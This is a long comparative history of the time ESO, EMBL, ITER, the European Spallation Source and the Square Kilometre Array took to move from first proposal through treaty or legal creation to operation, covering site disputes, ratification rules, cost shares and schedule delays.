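Governments signed the ESO convention before choosing a site for the observatory. The convention specified only that it would be in the southern hemisphere and left the choice to a unanimous vote of the future council. CERN's members, by contrast, had chosen Geneva before they signed. Leaving the site open kept the search for it, the longest piece of preparatory work, from delaying the treaty.

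Young astronomers and their assistants tested sites in South Africa, with interruptions, from late 1955 to the middle of 1963. American surveys begun in 1959 found excellent conditions in the Chilean Andes. Two ESO observers went to compare the sites in November 1962, a month after the signing. They reported long spells of clear weather and steadier images in Chile. On Cerro Tololo, a Chilean mountain, the temperature dropped by less than two degrees during a clear night, compared with more than four at two of the South African sites. A smaller drop is better because turbulence in cooling air blurs the image of a star.

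On 15 November 1963 the committee unanimously chose the Andes. Blaauw writes that the climate decided the matter and that politics never became the main consideration, although French astronomers had worried about the political situation in South Africa. ESO chose the mountain La Silla on 26 May 1964.

The late change did affect the date of first operation. In August 1963 Heckmann, by then ESO's provisional director, planned to have a 1-metre telescope the following year on Morado, a mountain owned by AURA, an association of American universities. AURA was willing to lease part of Morado, but ESO's governments strongly preferred to buy. By the time AURA had offered land further south, some of the governments wanted more independence from the Americans, even if it meant more delay and expense. ESO had to build its own road on La Silla, which it opened in March 1966.

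Observations there began at the end of 1966 with the 1-metre telescope, in a temporary dome. The president of Chile inaugurated the observatory on 25 March 1969. Astronomers from Marseille had observed from one of the South African test sites since 1961, but that was a temporary station, not the observatory the convention described.

ESO completed the large telescope much later still, in 1976. The design had stalled, and in September 1970 ESO agreed with CERN to collaborate on building the telescope. Astronomers waited twenty-three years for the main instrument Baade had proposed, although he had chosen an existing design to save time.

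### EMBL: an association, a conference and then a laboratory

The biologists took CERN as their model from the start. EMBO's *The meeting at CERN* quotes a 1981 account of how the idea arose, which EMBO itself calls a "founding myth". In that account, John Kendrew and James Watson visited CERN in December 1962, immediately after receiving their Nobel Prizes, and talked with the physicist Leo Szilard and CERN's Victor Weisskopf. Szilard suggested that Europe's molecular biologists should set up an international laboratory like CERN.

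Even if the details are right, the conversation at CERN was private. The first formal proposals came from Kendrew and the British biologist Conrad Waddington. According to EMBO's *History*, leading European biologists discussed and endorsed them at a meeting in Ravello, Italy, on 16 and 17 September 1963. Counting from that conversation instead would add nine months to EMBL's lead time.

In July 1964, ten months after Ravello, the biologists founded the European Molecular Biology Organization (EMBO). *Asilomar across the Atlantic* (Cassata and de Chadarevian, 2025) describes it as a private, Geneva-based association that functioned as a club of self-appointed elite scientists. EMBO aimed to run a European network of fellowships, travel grants, courses and workshops, and to establish a central laboratory. Both were meant to help Western Europe compete with the United States and stop losing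 scientists to it.

EMBO could start quickly because it needed no parliament's consent, but for the same reason it could not commit any government to pay for a laboratory. On 13 February 1969, twelve Western European countries signed a treaty creating the European Molecular Biology Conference (EMBC). A dispute over official languages had delayed the signing. In an interview published by EMBO, a historian of the organization says that West Germany asked for German to become the third official language, and Italy and Greece then made the same request for theirs. The compromise took several months. Max Perutz, the chairman of EMBO's council, complained that international agreement was "a difficult business" even when everyone agreed on the aim.

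The 1969 treaty separated a general programme of cooperation from "Special Projects", which member states could approve later, so it did not itself found the laboratory. The EMBC approved the laboratory as a Special Project on 28 June 1972, almost eight years after EMBO had set up a committee to pursue it.

### Why a central laboratory was in doubt

The case for CERN rested on a machine that no European country could afford alone. Molecular biology in the 1960s had no equivalent, and its leading groups worked in university departments and national institutes with equipment that a single country could buy. Biologists could reasonably fear that a central laboratory would take money and talented people from places already doing well. A finance ministry could ask why it should pay for a new institute abroad when it had others at home.

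EMBO's own programme made these questions harder to answer. Its fellowships and courses dealt with part of the brain drain at lower cost than a laboratory, and they didn't require governments to agree on a site. Once they existed, the laboratory's supporters had to show what it would add.

The founding agreement addresses these doubts in Article II. The laboratory must concentrate on work that is "not normally or easily carried out in national institutions" and should avoid duplicating theirs. The article also assigns it to develop advanced instruments, train scientists and provide facilities for visitors. EMBL's founders had to define the laboratory partly by what others were not doing, whereas CERN's convention could name two accelerators.

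Some governments remained unconvinced or at least uncommitted. The agreement was open to every member of the EMBC, but Spain, Greece and Norway left their spaces on the signature pages blank. The 1969 structure made it easy not to sign, since a state could support the fellowships without paying for the building.

### EMBL's threshold clause

Nine states signed the laboratory's agreement in Geneva on 10 May 1973, and Sweden signed the next day. Article XV required ratification by a majority of the ten states, including West Germany as the host, and the ratifying states had to provide at least 70 percent of contributions. The United Nations' *Agreement establishing the European Molecular Biology Laboratory* (1974) lists the ratifications deposited and the states' shares of contributions.

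| State | Instrument deposited | Share of contributions (%) | Running total (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Germany | 10 October 1973 | 25.93 | 25.93 |
| Denmark | 12 November 1973 | 2.28 | 28.21 |
| United Kingdom | 11 December 1973 | 18.51 | 46.72 |
| Switzerland | 14 December 1973 | 3.31 | 50.02 |
| Sweden | 15 February 1974 | 5.04 | 55.06 |
| Netherlands | 13 March 1974 | 4.92 | 59.98 |
| Israel | 17 April 1974 | 0.80 | 60.78 |
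| France | 4 July 1974 | 22.59 | 83.37 |

West Germany was the first state to ratify, and the Netherlands was the sixth, which gave the agreement its majority on 13 March 1974. The funding condition was met sixteen weeks later, when France ratified. France did not have a veto over EMBL, as it had over ESO, because Italy's 14.57 percent share would also have been enough. Italy and Austria had not ratified by July, but the agreement let them attend the council without a vote for up to two years.

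Ten countries signed the EMBL treaty in May 1973, and eight had ratified it when it took effect. EMBL's website instead gives July 1974 as the signing date and ten as the initial number of member states.

EMBL began work in Heidelberg and Hamburg in 1974, before it had a building of its own. It started construction in Heidelberg in 1975 and inaugurated the completed campus in 1978. In Hamburg it worked beside the synchrotron of DESY, a German physics laboratory, under an agreement signed in 1975. ESO took almost three years to go from legal existence to first operation, and CERN took about as long. EMBL took only months because biologists could start without a large new machine, although the lack of one had made the laboratory hard to justify.

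### Why copying the convention did not save the time

A ready-made convention saves drafting time, but drafting seldom delayed these projects. Blaauw explicitly attributes ESO's delay mainly to doubt about whether governments would pay, not to drafting. There were quarrels over details, but it helped that CERN was already working successfully under similar rules. Governments regarded nuclear physics as a necessity after the war and saw no comparable use in astronomy.

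His explanation fits the dates well up to 1960, when ESO's committee had no agreed text and no government was pressing it for one. It fits less well afterwards, because disputes about the text, over the German translation and over contributions, took up much of 1961 and the first months of 1962. Having a model to follow doesn't prevent two finance ministries from disagreeing about how to read a clause that costs one of them money. Even so, these disputes account for little more than one of the nine years before signature.

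French instability, the other obvious explanation for ESO's delay, is only a partial one. French governments were also short-lived in 1953 and 1954, yet France ratified CERN's convention within fifteen months of signing it, perhaps because CERN was a high enough priority to survive a change of minister. Cost does not explain the delay, because CERN's planners asked governments for several times what ESO's planners expected to spend.

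CERN's founders also had an interim agreement between governments, which ESO's and EMBL's founders did not copy in the same form. ESO's committee consisted mainly of astronomers, who had to persuade their governments one at a time. EMBL had an intermediate treaty, in 1969, but it made the laboratory an optional project and left the decision for later. Getting from that treaty to approval of the project took about as long as CERN had taken from first proposal to signature.

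The differences are smaller when measured from the point at which governments committed themselves. EMBL took two years from project approval to entry into force, CERN took two years and seven months from its interim agreement, and ESO took three years and six months from France's announcement. A good model may have helped at this last stage, especially for EMBL, but three cases are too few to show by how much.

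ESO's agreement with Chile shows how quickly an agreement can be concluded when it is based on an existing one and the government concerned wants it. The committee told Heckmann in July 1963 to ask the Chilean government about its conditions. Several people had urged him to act before Chile's 1964 elections. He and ESO's legal adviser based the agreement on the one Chile already had with a United Nations commission in Santiago, and the two sides signed it on 6 November. It was simpler than ESO's convention because it had only two parties and no budget to divide. When Heckmann returned to Europe, the chairman of the provisional finance committee reproached him for exceeding his authority, since the member governments had not examined the text. Heckmann later wrote that consulting them would probably only have delayed the agreement by months or years.

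## ITER: twenty-two years from summit to legal entity

The ITER reactor is meant to show whether fusion, the joining of light atomic nuclei, can become a practical source of power. The leaders of the United States and the Soviet Union proposed it in November 1985. The organization building it was established on 24 October 2007, twenty-one years and eleven months later. As with ESO and EMBL, nearly all of that time passed before the founding agreement was signed. Unlike ESO, whose astronomers spent years trying to get ministers' attention, ITER had the attention of the superpowers from the start.

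| Milestone | Date | Time since first proposal |
|---|---|---|
| First proposal | November 1985 | |
| First intergovernmental commitment (to a joint design) | 1986 | About 1 year |
| Signature | 21 November 2006 | 21 years |
| Entry into force | 24 October 2007 | 21 years 11 months |
| First operation | 2034 (planned) | 48 to 49 years |

### A design without a decision to build

Fusion scientists had discussed sharing large machines before the Geneva summit. In *The ITER Agreement*, Michael Roberts traces the idea to a working group that came out of the 1982 Versailles summit. Roberts, who managed the US energy department's international fusion programmes from 1979 to 2006, took part in the group. It drew up a Western plan in 1983 and 1984, and talks with the Soviet Union followed. By the time of the Geneva summit, the Soviet physicist Evgeny Velikhov had conceived what became ITER.

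In Geneva, Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev called for "the widest practicable development of international cooperation" in fusion, a phrase quoted in ITER's *10 years ago* (2016). According to ITER's history page, the commitment to a specific facility came only a year later, when the United States, the Soviet Union, Japan and Euratom (the European Atomic Energy Community) agreed to design one together. Counting from that agreement would shorten the total to about twenty-one years.

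Work on the design started only in the spring of 1988, according to the Max Planck Institute for Plasma Physics' *Milestones*, which gives the dates of each phase. About 50 physicists and engineers worked on the concept at the institute in Garching, near Munich, and submitted it in December 1990. The detailed engineering design began nineteen months later, in July 1992, and took about 240 people six years. The Garching team designed the parts inside the reactor vessel, a team at Naka in Japan designed the magnets and support structure, and a team in San Diego handled safety and coordination. The supervising council met in Moscow.

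The partners had promised one another only a design. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2006)240* (2006) describes the result as a complete engineering design and the technical data needed for "future decisions on the construction". The leaders' support in 1985 had therefore not obliged any of the four governments to pay for a reactor.

In 1998 the engineers submitted a final design report that all the partners accepted, and industry had built and tested prototypes of the main components. But the partners were short of money and did not decide to build ITER. Instead, the council asked whether a different design would cost less. The United States withdrew from the project that year, though it continued some of the technology work until mid-1999. Europe, Japan and Russia changed the design to save money while keeping its scientific aims, and finished in mid-2001.

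### Four sites and eighteen months of deadlock

Formal negotiations opened in November 2001, a year after EU ministers authorized the Commission to negotiate for Euratom. The Max Planck Institute gives 1991 as the start of the governments' talks, which is probably a misprint. The first participants were Canada, Euratom, Japan and Russia. China and the United States joined in February 2003 and South Korea in June. Canada left in December 2003, and India joined two years later. Each new member needed a share of the cost and of the manufacturing.

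Governments offered four sites, in Canada, France, Spain and Japan. At the end of November 2003, Europe's ministers voted unanimously for the French site over the Spanish one. The French site was Cadarache, beside a large nuclear research centre in Provence. Because Canada withdrew, Cadarache's only competitor was Rokkasho, in northern Japan. By December the negotiators had reached what the Commission calls a "stand-off".

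CERN's council had chosen Geneva in five months, and ESO's governments had signed their convention before choosing a site. ITER's negotiators could not easily leave the site open, because much of their agreement depended on which party would host the reactor. The host would pay about half the construction cost and the others about a tenth each. It would also have to provide the land, a power supply of up to 500 megawatts, roads that could carry enormous components and an international school. Its nuclear safety law would apply to the reactor. In return, it would gain jobs. At the signing, President Jacques Chirac put the number at nearly 3,000, direct and indirect, in the region around Cadarache.

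The deadlock lasted eighteen months, until ministers met in Moscow on 28 June 2005 and agreed unanimously on Cadarache. There were six members at the time, and India became the seventh that December. ITER's anniversary article mistakenly credits the decision to all seven.

The Commission explains how Europe and Japan got there. They settled what the host and the losing candidate should each give and receive, which made it easier for one of them to lose. Japan obtained four things:

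- Europe and Japan would each contribute 46 billion yen (€339 million) to joint fusion research in Japan, known as the Broader Approach.
- Europe would transfer to Japanese suppliers some of the components it had undertaken to provide, worth about 10 percent of the construction cost.
- Japan would have more of the staff than its own 10 percent contribution would normally justify.
- Europe would support a Japanese candidate for director-general. The post went to Kaname Ikeda.

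Japanese companies could therefore expect to make about a fifth of the reactor, while Japan paid for a tenth. This was expensive for Europe, which had to pay for work its own companies would not be doing, and it complicated the manufacturing plan before anyone had ordered a component.

Europe and Japan initialled the Broader Approach agreement on 22 November 2006, the day after the ITER signing, and signed it in February 2007. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *ITER ITA Newsletter* (2006) describes the agreement's three projects. The first was the engineering design of a facility for testing materials under fusion conditions. The second was the upgrade of an existing Japanese tokamak (a doughnut-shaped machine that, like ITER, confines hot gas with magnets). The third was a research centre for computer simulation, remote experiments and the design of a later demonstration power plant.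 World Nuclear News' *Fusion project implementation agreed* reported that Japan would host the materials facility, but the agreement covered only its design.

Japan's upgraded tokamak, JT-60SA, is now the largest in operation, according to the American Nuclear Society's *ITER begins operations at its magnet cold test facility*. ITER's members are still assembling their tokamak at Cadarache, the site they chose over Japan's.

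At the signing ceremony, Takeshi Iwaya, Japan's senior vice-minister for foreign affairs, said that Japan had conceded so that the project could start early and the partnership could continue. These reasons are compatible with the Commission's account, but they had applied equally in December 2003. The compensation had changed since then, so it probably did more to end the dispute.

### From the site decision to the treaty

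The negotiators needed another nine months to finish the text. On 1 April 2006 they adopted a final report that included the treaty, a schedule, draft staff rules and a division of the components into about 90 packages, each assigned to a member.

The cost shares, 50 percent for Europe and 10 percent for each of the other six members, add up to 110 percent of the original cost estimate. The extra 10 percent was a reserve that the council could release by unanimous decision. Without the reserve, Europe paid five-elevenths of the estimate (about 45.5 percent) and each other member one-eleventh (about 9.1 percent). Before India joined, the shares would have added up to exactly 100 percent, so the reserve probably came from India's late entry.

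Almost eight months passed between the final report and the signing of the agreement. The parties initialled it in Brussels on 24 May 2006, and the US Department of Energy then sent it to Congress for a 120-day review required by a 2005 law. On 29 September the chairman of the House science committee wrote that he was satisfied. Ministers signed the agreement at the Elysée Palace in Paris on 21 November.

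Under Article 22, the treaty would enter into force thirty days after all seven parties had ratified it, so any one of them could have prevented the organization from existing. The only precaution was that if the treaty was not in force a year after signature, its depositary, the IAEA's director general, would call a meeting to decide what to do.

The meeting was not needed, because the treaty took effect on 24 October 2007, four weeks before the year was up. China was the last to ratify, according to *ITER agreement activated*, an article from CORDIS, the EU's research news service. ITER's treaty took eleven months from signature to entry into force, compared with fifteen for CERN's convention, which did not require every signatory to ratify.

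This was partly because seven ratifications covered far more than seven countries. Euratom ratified for all its member states through a decision of EU ministers, so ITER did not have to wait for some two dozen national parliaments. The American review also took place before signature, so some of the usual domestic delay came earlier. A clause that requires every party's consent is less risky when there are few parties and each has already reviewed the text at home.

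### Eleven months of provisional application

The parties began setting up the organization before ratifying the treaty. Along with the treaty, they signed an arrangement for provisional application, which took effect at once. Each party agreed to abide by the treaty's terms as far as its domestic laws allowed.

Ministers held the first meeting of an Interim ITER Council that same afternoon. They gave the organization access to resources and authorized Ikeda, who was formally still the nominee, to bring it into operation. CERN's founders had needed a separate interim agreement and eleven weeks of ratifications to reach a similar point.

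About 60 people were already working at Cadarache, in temporary buildings and under various contracts. The first had arrived in late 2005, a few months after the site decision. By November 2007, when the permanent council first met, there were 170, according to *ITER Update* (2017). Workers had only just begun to clear the site, and the design was under review again.

Provisional application therefore allowed ITER to recruit and organize, but construction did not get far. CERN had started excavating before its convention took effect, whereas construction at Cadarache began only in 2010. Before then, the organization had to start nuclear licensing, prepare the site and wait for members to set up the agencies that would supply their components. The arrangement saved at most eleven months, and probably less.

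The provisional arrangement also gave the partners less security than the treaty did. Any party could leave with 120 days' notice. Under the treaty, members other than the host may give notice only after ten years, and they still owe their share of construction if they leave. Europe, as host, has no right to withdraw.

ITER's founding date is easy to get wrong because the organization was already working before it legally existed. ITER's anniversary article describes the project as "born twice", in 1985 and on the day the treaty was signed, but it did not gain legal existence under the treaty on either date.

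### How the twenty-two years divide

| Period | What happened | Approximate length |
|---|---|---|
| November 1985 to spring 1988 | Agreement to cooperate and preparations for design | 2 years 5 months |
| Spring 1988 to December 1990 | Conceptual design | 2 years 8 months |
| December 1990 to July 1992 | Gap before the next design phase | 1 year 7 months |
| July 1992 to mid-1998 | Engineering design | 6 years |
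| Mid-1998 to mid-2001 | Redesign to cut the cost | 3 years |
| Mid-2001 to November 2001 | Gap before negotiations | 4 months |
| November 2001 to April 2006 | Formal negotiations | 4 years 5 months |
| April to November 2006 | Domestic review and preparation for signature | 8 months |
| November 2006 to October 2007 | Ratification | 11 months |

The two original design phases took eight years and eight months. Negotiations took four years and five months, a third of which was spent deadlocked over the site, and the final formalities took another year and seven months. The gaps when the project waited for governments totaled four years and four months.

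The redesign could count as either design or waiting. Engineers worked throughout, but they already had a design that all the partners had accepted, and they lacked a government willing to pay for it. If the redesign counts as waiting, the wait for political commitment comes to more than seven years, almost as long as the original design work.

Roberts divides the history more simply, into two stages. The years from 1985 to about 2000 dealt with the "What of ITER" (its scientific aims and design), and the negotiations from 2001 dealt with the "How" (money, governance and law). This division fits the order of events well, and doing the two jobs one after the other was a cause of the delay. CERN's designers had kept working on the large accelerator while governments negotiated, but ITER's partners waited almost sixteen years for a final design before starting formal talks. The new organization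 was reviewing that design again within weeks of its founding.

Roberts thinks the long collaboration also built trust. He recalls that in 1979 American and Japanese officials argued for eight hours over a plan for 29 research visits, and that two decades later they could approve hundreds of exchanges in a minute. That trust may have helped with the treaty's many technical provisions, but it did not prevent Europe and Japan, both partners since 1986, from disagreeing over the site for a year and a half.

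He also expected later projects to reuse the ITER agreement with only minor changes, since nobody would want to negotiate the same compromises again. ESO and EMBL had CERN's convention as a model but gained little time from it. ITER's treaty took longer to negotiate, so copying it might save more, but any new project would still have to settle its site and the division of manufacturing.

### First operation: from 2015 to 2034

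When ministers signed the treaty, they hoped that ITER would operate by 2015, World Nuclear News reported at the time. The forecast has changed several times since. Most versions gave a date for "first plasma," when the machine first turns gas into plasma, the electrically charged state in which fusion can take place. A later milestone is operation with deuterium and tritium, the two heavy forms of hydrogen that ITER will use as fuel at full power.

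| Forecast | First plasma or start of research | Operation with deuterium and tritium |
|---|---|---|
| At signature, 2006 | 2015 | |
| Early target for first plasma | 2018 | |
| Schedule before the 2016 revision | 2020 | |
| 2016 baseline | December 2025 | 2035 |
| 2024 baseline | 2034 | 2039 |

World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026) calls 2018 the original target for first plasma, although an earlier hope was 2015. The 2020 date is inferred from a 2016 news report carried by Energy Bulletin, which put the new date five years after the old one.

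The move from 2025 to 2034 overstates the latest delay, because the two dates refer to different events. Nuclear Engineering International describes the first plasma planned for 2025 as a low-power one, in a machine with known defects. The 2024 plan drops that step. Engineers will install more of the machine before starting 27 months of research in 2034, with deuterium fusion due in 2035. Between the two plans, operation at full magnetic energy slipped three years, from 2033 to 2036, and operation with deuterium and tritium slipped four, from 2035 to 2039.

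A low-power test would hardly have counted as first operation, so 2034 is the best date for comparison. That is about twenty-seven years after entry into force, whereas CERN and ESO each took around three.

The 2024 baseline is still the current official schedule. In November 2024, the council endorsed the baseline's "overall approach" and asked for clearer phases and lower risks (ITER, 2024). The council later said that the first phase runs to the end of 2028 (ITER, 2025). In its June 2026 statement, it still referred to work under the 2024 baseline and announced no new dates (ITER, 2026).

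In July 2026, almost six months ahead of schedule, workers placed the sixth of the nine modules that form the reactor's core, and they placed the seventh on 25 and 26 November, according to Voltgrid News' *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (2026). The last should be in place by mid-2027, after which the teams have to join the modules together.

### How much of the delay comes from the treaty

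The negotiators decided that members would provide more than 80 percent of the construction resources in kind, mostly as finished components. Each member would buy or make its components through its own national agency. This let governments spend most of their contributions at home and gave their industries experience with fusion technology, but ITER's director-general had to assemble a machine from parts that those agencies had ordered. Under the treaty, moving a component from one member to another requires the consent of the members concerned. Before the treaty was signed, the Commission noted that the arrangement created "a high degree of interdependency".

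The vacuum vessel, the steel chamber in which fusion will take place, is an example of what could go wrong. It consists of nine sectors, each 14 metres high, which have to fit together to within a few millimetres. Europe was to make seven and South Korea two, but a 2016 agreement transferred two of Europe's sectors to Korea. Korea delivered its last sector in November 2024. Europe's last arrived only in October 2026, sixteen years after manufacturing began, according to World Nuclear News' *Europe delivers final ITER vacuum vessel sector* (2026). Under the 2016 schedule, the reactor should have started running ten months earlier. Some of the sectors and their thermal shields also needed repairs.

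A single buyer could also have received late and faulty parts, and the other causes were substantial. In slides presenting the 2024 baseline, ITER's Alain Becoulet lists late deliveries (for example, of the vacuum vessel), quality problems, difficulties with the regulator, Covid and unrealistic plans. He does not say how many years of delay each caused. Of these, late deliveries are most closely connected with contributions in kind. The regulator's role follows partly from the treaty, which places ITER under French nuclear safety law, but Japan or any other host would also have had to license the reactor. Unrealistic planning cannot be blamed on the treaty in the same way.

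Costs have also risen. CORDIS put construction at €5 billion in 2007, and by October 2025 the estimate for Europe's contribution alone was €25.8 billion, according to *Brussels bets on fusion power* (Feore, 2026).

The members have kept the basic system of contributions in kind, yet in November 2025 the council reported that ITER was somewhat ahead of the 2024 schedule and spending less than planned (ITER 2025). So the system does not make delay inevitable, although a schedule written after most of the components had been made is easier to keep than one written earlier.

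## The European Spallation Source and the Square Kilometre Array Observatory: companies first, then a permanent body

The European Spallation Source (ESS) took about twenty-four years from first proposal to legal existence, and the Square Kilometre Array Observatory (SKAO) took thirty years and three months, both longer than ITER. In each case, scientists spent about twenty years on studies and memoranda before governments committed much. An ordinary company in a host country then ran the project until a permanent organization took over. A company needs no treaty, so the partners could hire staff and finish the design while they were still negotiating.

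| Milestone | ESS | Time since first proposal | SKAO | Time since first proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First proposal | 1991 | | October 1990 | |
| First intergovernmental commitment | 3 February 2011 (memorandum on design) | About 20 years | November 2011 (founding of the company) | 21 years |
| Signature | None (no founding treaty) | | 12 March 2019 | 28 years 5 months |
| Entry into force, or other legal creation | 31 August 2015 | About 24 years | 15 January 2021 | 30 years 3 months |
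| First operation | Late 2027 or early 2028 (planned) | 36 to 37 years | Mid-2020s (forecast in 2021) | About 35 years |

### Twelve years of ESS designs and no decision

In a spallation source, an accelerator fires protons at a heavy metal target. The collisions release neutrons, which researchers use to study materials at the atomic and molecular level.

West Germany had already tried to build a spallation source, called SNQ. Its research centre at Jülich spent several years and 120 million marks on the project before the government ended it in 1984 or 1985. Europhysics News (1991) reported that a study panel wanted to examine a new facility, using the experience of Jülich and of ISIS, Britain's spallation source. Jülich and the Rutherford Appleton Laboratory, the home of ISIS, began studying a European source in 1991 after an initiative from the European Commission, according to Europhysics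 News (1994).

Martin and Planner (1992), in *Accelerator Design Parameters for a European Pulsed Spallation Neutron Source*, reported that a workshop had settled on an average beam power of 5 megawatts, with 50 pulses a second, each shorter than 3 millionths of a second. The organization's statutes still specified 5 megawatts in 2015, but the pulses were by then roughly a thousand times longer, and there were 14 a second.

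A feasibility study followed in 1996. About 20 laboratories, universities and research organizations eventually joined the work, and they presented a full proposal in Bonn on 16 and 17 May 2002. According to a later report by the European Spallation Source (2004), they expected governments to approve the project in early 2004 and construction to take up to eight years. Europe would then be only four or five years behind the United States and Japan, which were building their own spallation sources.

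Governments did not approve the ESS proposal. CORDIS's *Final Report Summary*, on a later EU project that prepared for the ESS, says that the American and Japanese sources went ahead while the process in Europe was slow, especially politically. An OECD forum had concluded in the late 1990s that the world needed three such neutron sources, so the scientific case was not the main obstacle. The summary also notes that Europe already had the most powerful continuous neutron source, a reactor at the Institut Laue-Langevin in Grenoble, and a wide network of national facilities. A finance ministry could therefore postpone the ESS and its country's scientists would still have facilities to use. EMBL's founders had met the same difficulty.

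In 2003 the project got a technical endorsement from ESFRI, a forum that the EU's research ministers had set up to advise on large facilities. ESFRI's working group on neutrons included people from the ESS project, ISIS and the Grenoble institute. ESFRI concluded that the best design was a 5-megawatt source with long pulses, one target station and 22 instruments. This settled what to build but did not provide a site or any money.

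### Lund and the Swedish company

Governments chose Lund as the site in 2009, six years after scientists completed the European design. These dates come from *European Spallation Source update* (Fragneto, 2024), a presentation by the facility's science director. The other candidates were Bilbao in Spain and Debrecen in Hungary. According to Wikipedia's *European Spallation Source*, the contest was settled by making Lund the main site and giving Bilbao work on key components. Hungary tentatively backed Lund on 18 December 2009, which ended Debrecen's candidacy.

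Spain's compensation resembled what Japan had received for giving up its bid to host ITER, but was far smaller. Annexes to the statutes (European Spallation Source, 2021, consolidated version) list thirteen pieces of preparatory work by ESS-Bilbao, most of them on the accelerator or the target, worth about €5 million in total. Even so, Spain did not become a member until 2018.

A Swedish limited company, European Spallation Source ESS AB, ran the project in the meantime. On 3 February 2011 the partners signed a memorandum of understanding in which they agreed to update the design and said they intended to take part in construction and operation. They extended the memorandum in 2012 and 2014. The work produced a cost book in March 2013 and a technical design report in April 2013, which together set a ceiling of €1,843 million for construction.

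The partners paid for this stage very unevenly. By June 2015 the project had received cash from only three countries:

| Country | Cash received by June 2015 (€ million) |
|---|---|
| Sweden (counted from January 2013) | 192.8 |
| Denmark | 67.6 |
| Czech Republic | 2.7 |

Sweden and Denmark, the two host countries, therefore supplied 99 percent of the cash. The other countries mostly contributed work. The annexes list 83 in-kind contributions to the design phase, worth €44.8 million in total, and German institutes made nearly half of them by value. A German laboratory could study detectors under a contract with a Swedish company before any ministry in Berlin had to decide whether to pay for construction.

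The company could also build without waiting for the others, and it started construction on a greenfield site in 2014, a year before the permanent organization existed.

### How governments found an ERIC

The partners chose to become a European Research Infrastructure Consortium (ERIC), a legal form that the EU created by regulation in June 2009. The regulation already contains the general rules for such bodies and already applies as law across the EU, so the countries that want to found one do not need a separate treaty for their parliaments to ratify. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2015/1478* (2015) records the steps for the ESS:

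1. Eleven countries agreed on Sweden as the host and asked the Commission to set up the organization.
2. The Commission assessed the application and found that it met the regulation's requirements.
3. A committee established under the regulation gave its opinion.
4. The Commission adopted a decision, with the organization's statutes as an annex.

The Commission adopted the decision on 19 August 2015 and published it on 28 August. It took effect on 31 August, as EU Monitor's *Implementing decision 2015/1478* (2015) confirms, although the project's own announcement, issued the day after the adoption, gave the effective date as 28 August. This last legal step took twelve days, whereas the treaties of CERN, ESO, EMBL and ITER took eleven to fifteen months from signature to entry into force.

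The statutes also gave Sweden 45 days to call the new council's first meeting. Before that meeting, Sweden could take urgent legal action on the organization's behalf unless a founding member objected within five working days.

An ERIC can include countries outside the EU, and Norway and Switzerland were founding members of this one. The statutes require only three members, at least one of them an EU state, and don't specify how much of the budget they must cover. The founders therefore had to decide how much money was enough, which a treaty would set in a threshold clause. Their pledges came to about four-fifths of the construction cost. Sweden promised €645 million, or 35 percent of the cost ceiling, and Denmark €230 million, or 12 percent.

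The ERIC procedure could not speed up agreement on those pledges. Two years and five months passed between the cost book and the Commission's decision, and eleven governments had to agree on the sites, shares and statutes, just as they would have for a treaty. Belgium, the Netherlands, Spain and the United Kingdom had taken part in the preparations but joined only as observers, without a vote. Under the statutes, new members that joined in the first twelve months did so on the founders' terms, while later ones had to make an extra payment towards what the organization had already spent. Britain became a member within that period, in June 2016, with a pledge of €184.3 million. Spain became one after the deadline, in April 2018, with a pledge of €55.3 million. Belgium and the Netherlands were still observers in 2021.

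Until operation starts, ESS members have votes in proportion to their contributions to construction. Britain asked for something similar at ESO in 1960 but did not get it. Sweden began with more than two-fifths of the founders' votes, although no decision can pass if more than half of the members oppose it. Weighted voting may make it easier for a host to accept a larger bill, but smaller members give up the equal vote they have at CERN.

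Later changes are also simpler than in a treaty organization. In March 2021 the members corrected the Czech contribution from the €5.52 million given in the original statutes to €36.86 million. This amendment did not touch the parts of the statutes that need the Commission's approval. Britain and Spain joined by resolution of the council. By contrast, an amendment to the SKAO's convention takes effect only after every member has accepted it under its own domestic procedures.

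### First neutrons: from 2019 to 2027

The new legal form did not keep the facility on schedule. In *ESS Conceptual Design Report*, Peggs (2012) expected construction to start in 2013 and first neutrons in 2019. The 2015 statutes kept the 2019 date and planned initial operation from 2019 to 2025, including the start of the programme for outside researchers, and normal operation from 2026. The schedule assumed that staff and money would arrive on time.

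The European Spallation Source's *Progress in line with the updated plan* reports that the council approved a revised plan in December 2021 and that the members then had to discuss how to pay for two more years, 2026 and 2027. Slides from the European Spallation Source (2023) gave May 2025 as the date when protons would first hit the target and produce the first neutrons. In October 2025 the forecast was February 2026.

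Late in 2025, a dip in the power supply damaged the moderator, the component that slows the neutrons to a useful energy. The European Spallation Source's *On the Road to Science* (2026) says that managers decided to install a second moderator, already planned as a spare, and have it ready in the last quarter of 2026. Meanwhile, other work continued. Sweden's radiation safety authority granted a licence for trial operation with neutrons on 11 February 2026. In early July, the accelerator team finished a second round of tests in which the beam ran the full length of the machine into a dump, a block that safely absorbs it.

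The European Spallation Source now expects first neutrons in early 2027, according to its *ESS completes Beam on Dump 2, advancing toward first neutrons* (2026). Its managers hope scientists will be doing experiments by the end of 2027. User operation is due to start at the beginning of 2028, according to both April slides from the European Spallation Source (2026) and LINXS's interview with the science director, *Giovanna Fragneto*. The slides give 7 to 10 instruments for the start of user operation.

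The European Spallation Source will also be smaller when it opens than its statutes specify. Its accelerator will deliver 2 megawatts at full operation instead of 5, and the current plan is for 15 instruments instead of 22. It will have taken more than eleven years to go from legal creation to first neutrons, far longer than CERN or ESO took to reach first operation.

### Twenty-one years of memoranda for the Square Kilometre Array

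The Square Kilometre Array began as a proposal for a telescope to detect hydrogen in very distant galaxies. Hydrogen gives off a faint radio signal, and astronomers calculated that they would need about a square kilometre of collecting area to pick it up. Peter Wilkinson, of Jodrell Bank in England, made the scientific case for such a telescope in October 1990 at a conference in Socorro, New Mexico. In the same session Yurij Parijskij, a Soviet astronomer, argued for building one of the same size by 2000, before rising radio interference drowned out the signals.

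This account comes from Ekers (2012), *The History of the Square Kilometre Array (SKA)*. Ron Ekers, an Australian radio astronomer, took part from the early years and openly includes his own opinions. SKAO's *History of the SKA project* dates the first ideas earlier, to the early 1980s in one sentence and the late 1980s in another. Several groups had separate plans for large telescopes before 1990, but these merged at Socorro. A stricter count would start in September 1993, when an international scientific body first resolved to work on a shared telescope, and would reduce the time to entry into force to twenty-seven years and four months.

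Over the following years the astronomers made a series of agreements, each a little firmer than the one before:

- In September 1993 the International Union of Radio Science set up a working group of nine people from nine countries to study the science and the technology.
- In 1997 eight institutions from six countries signed an agreement to develop technology together.
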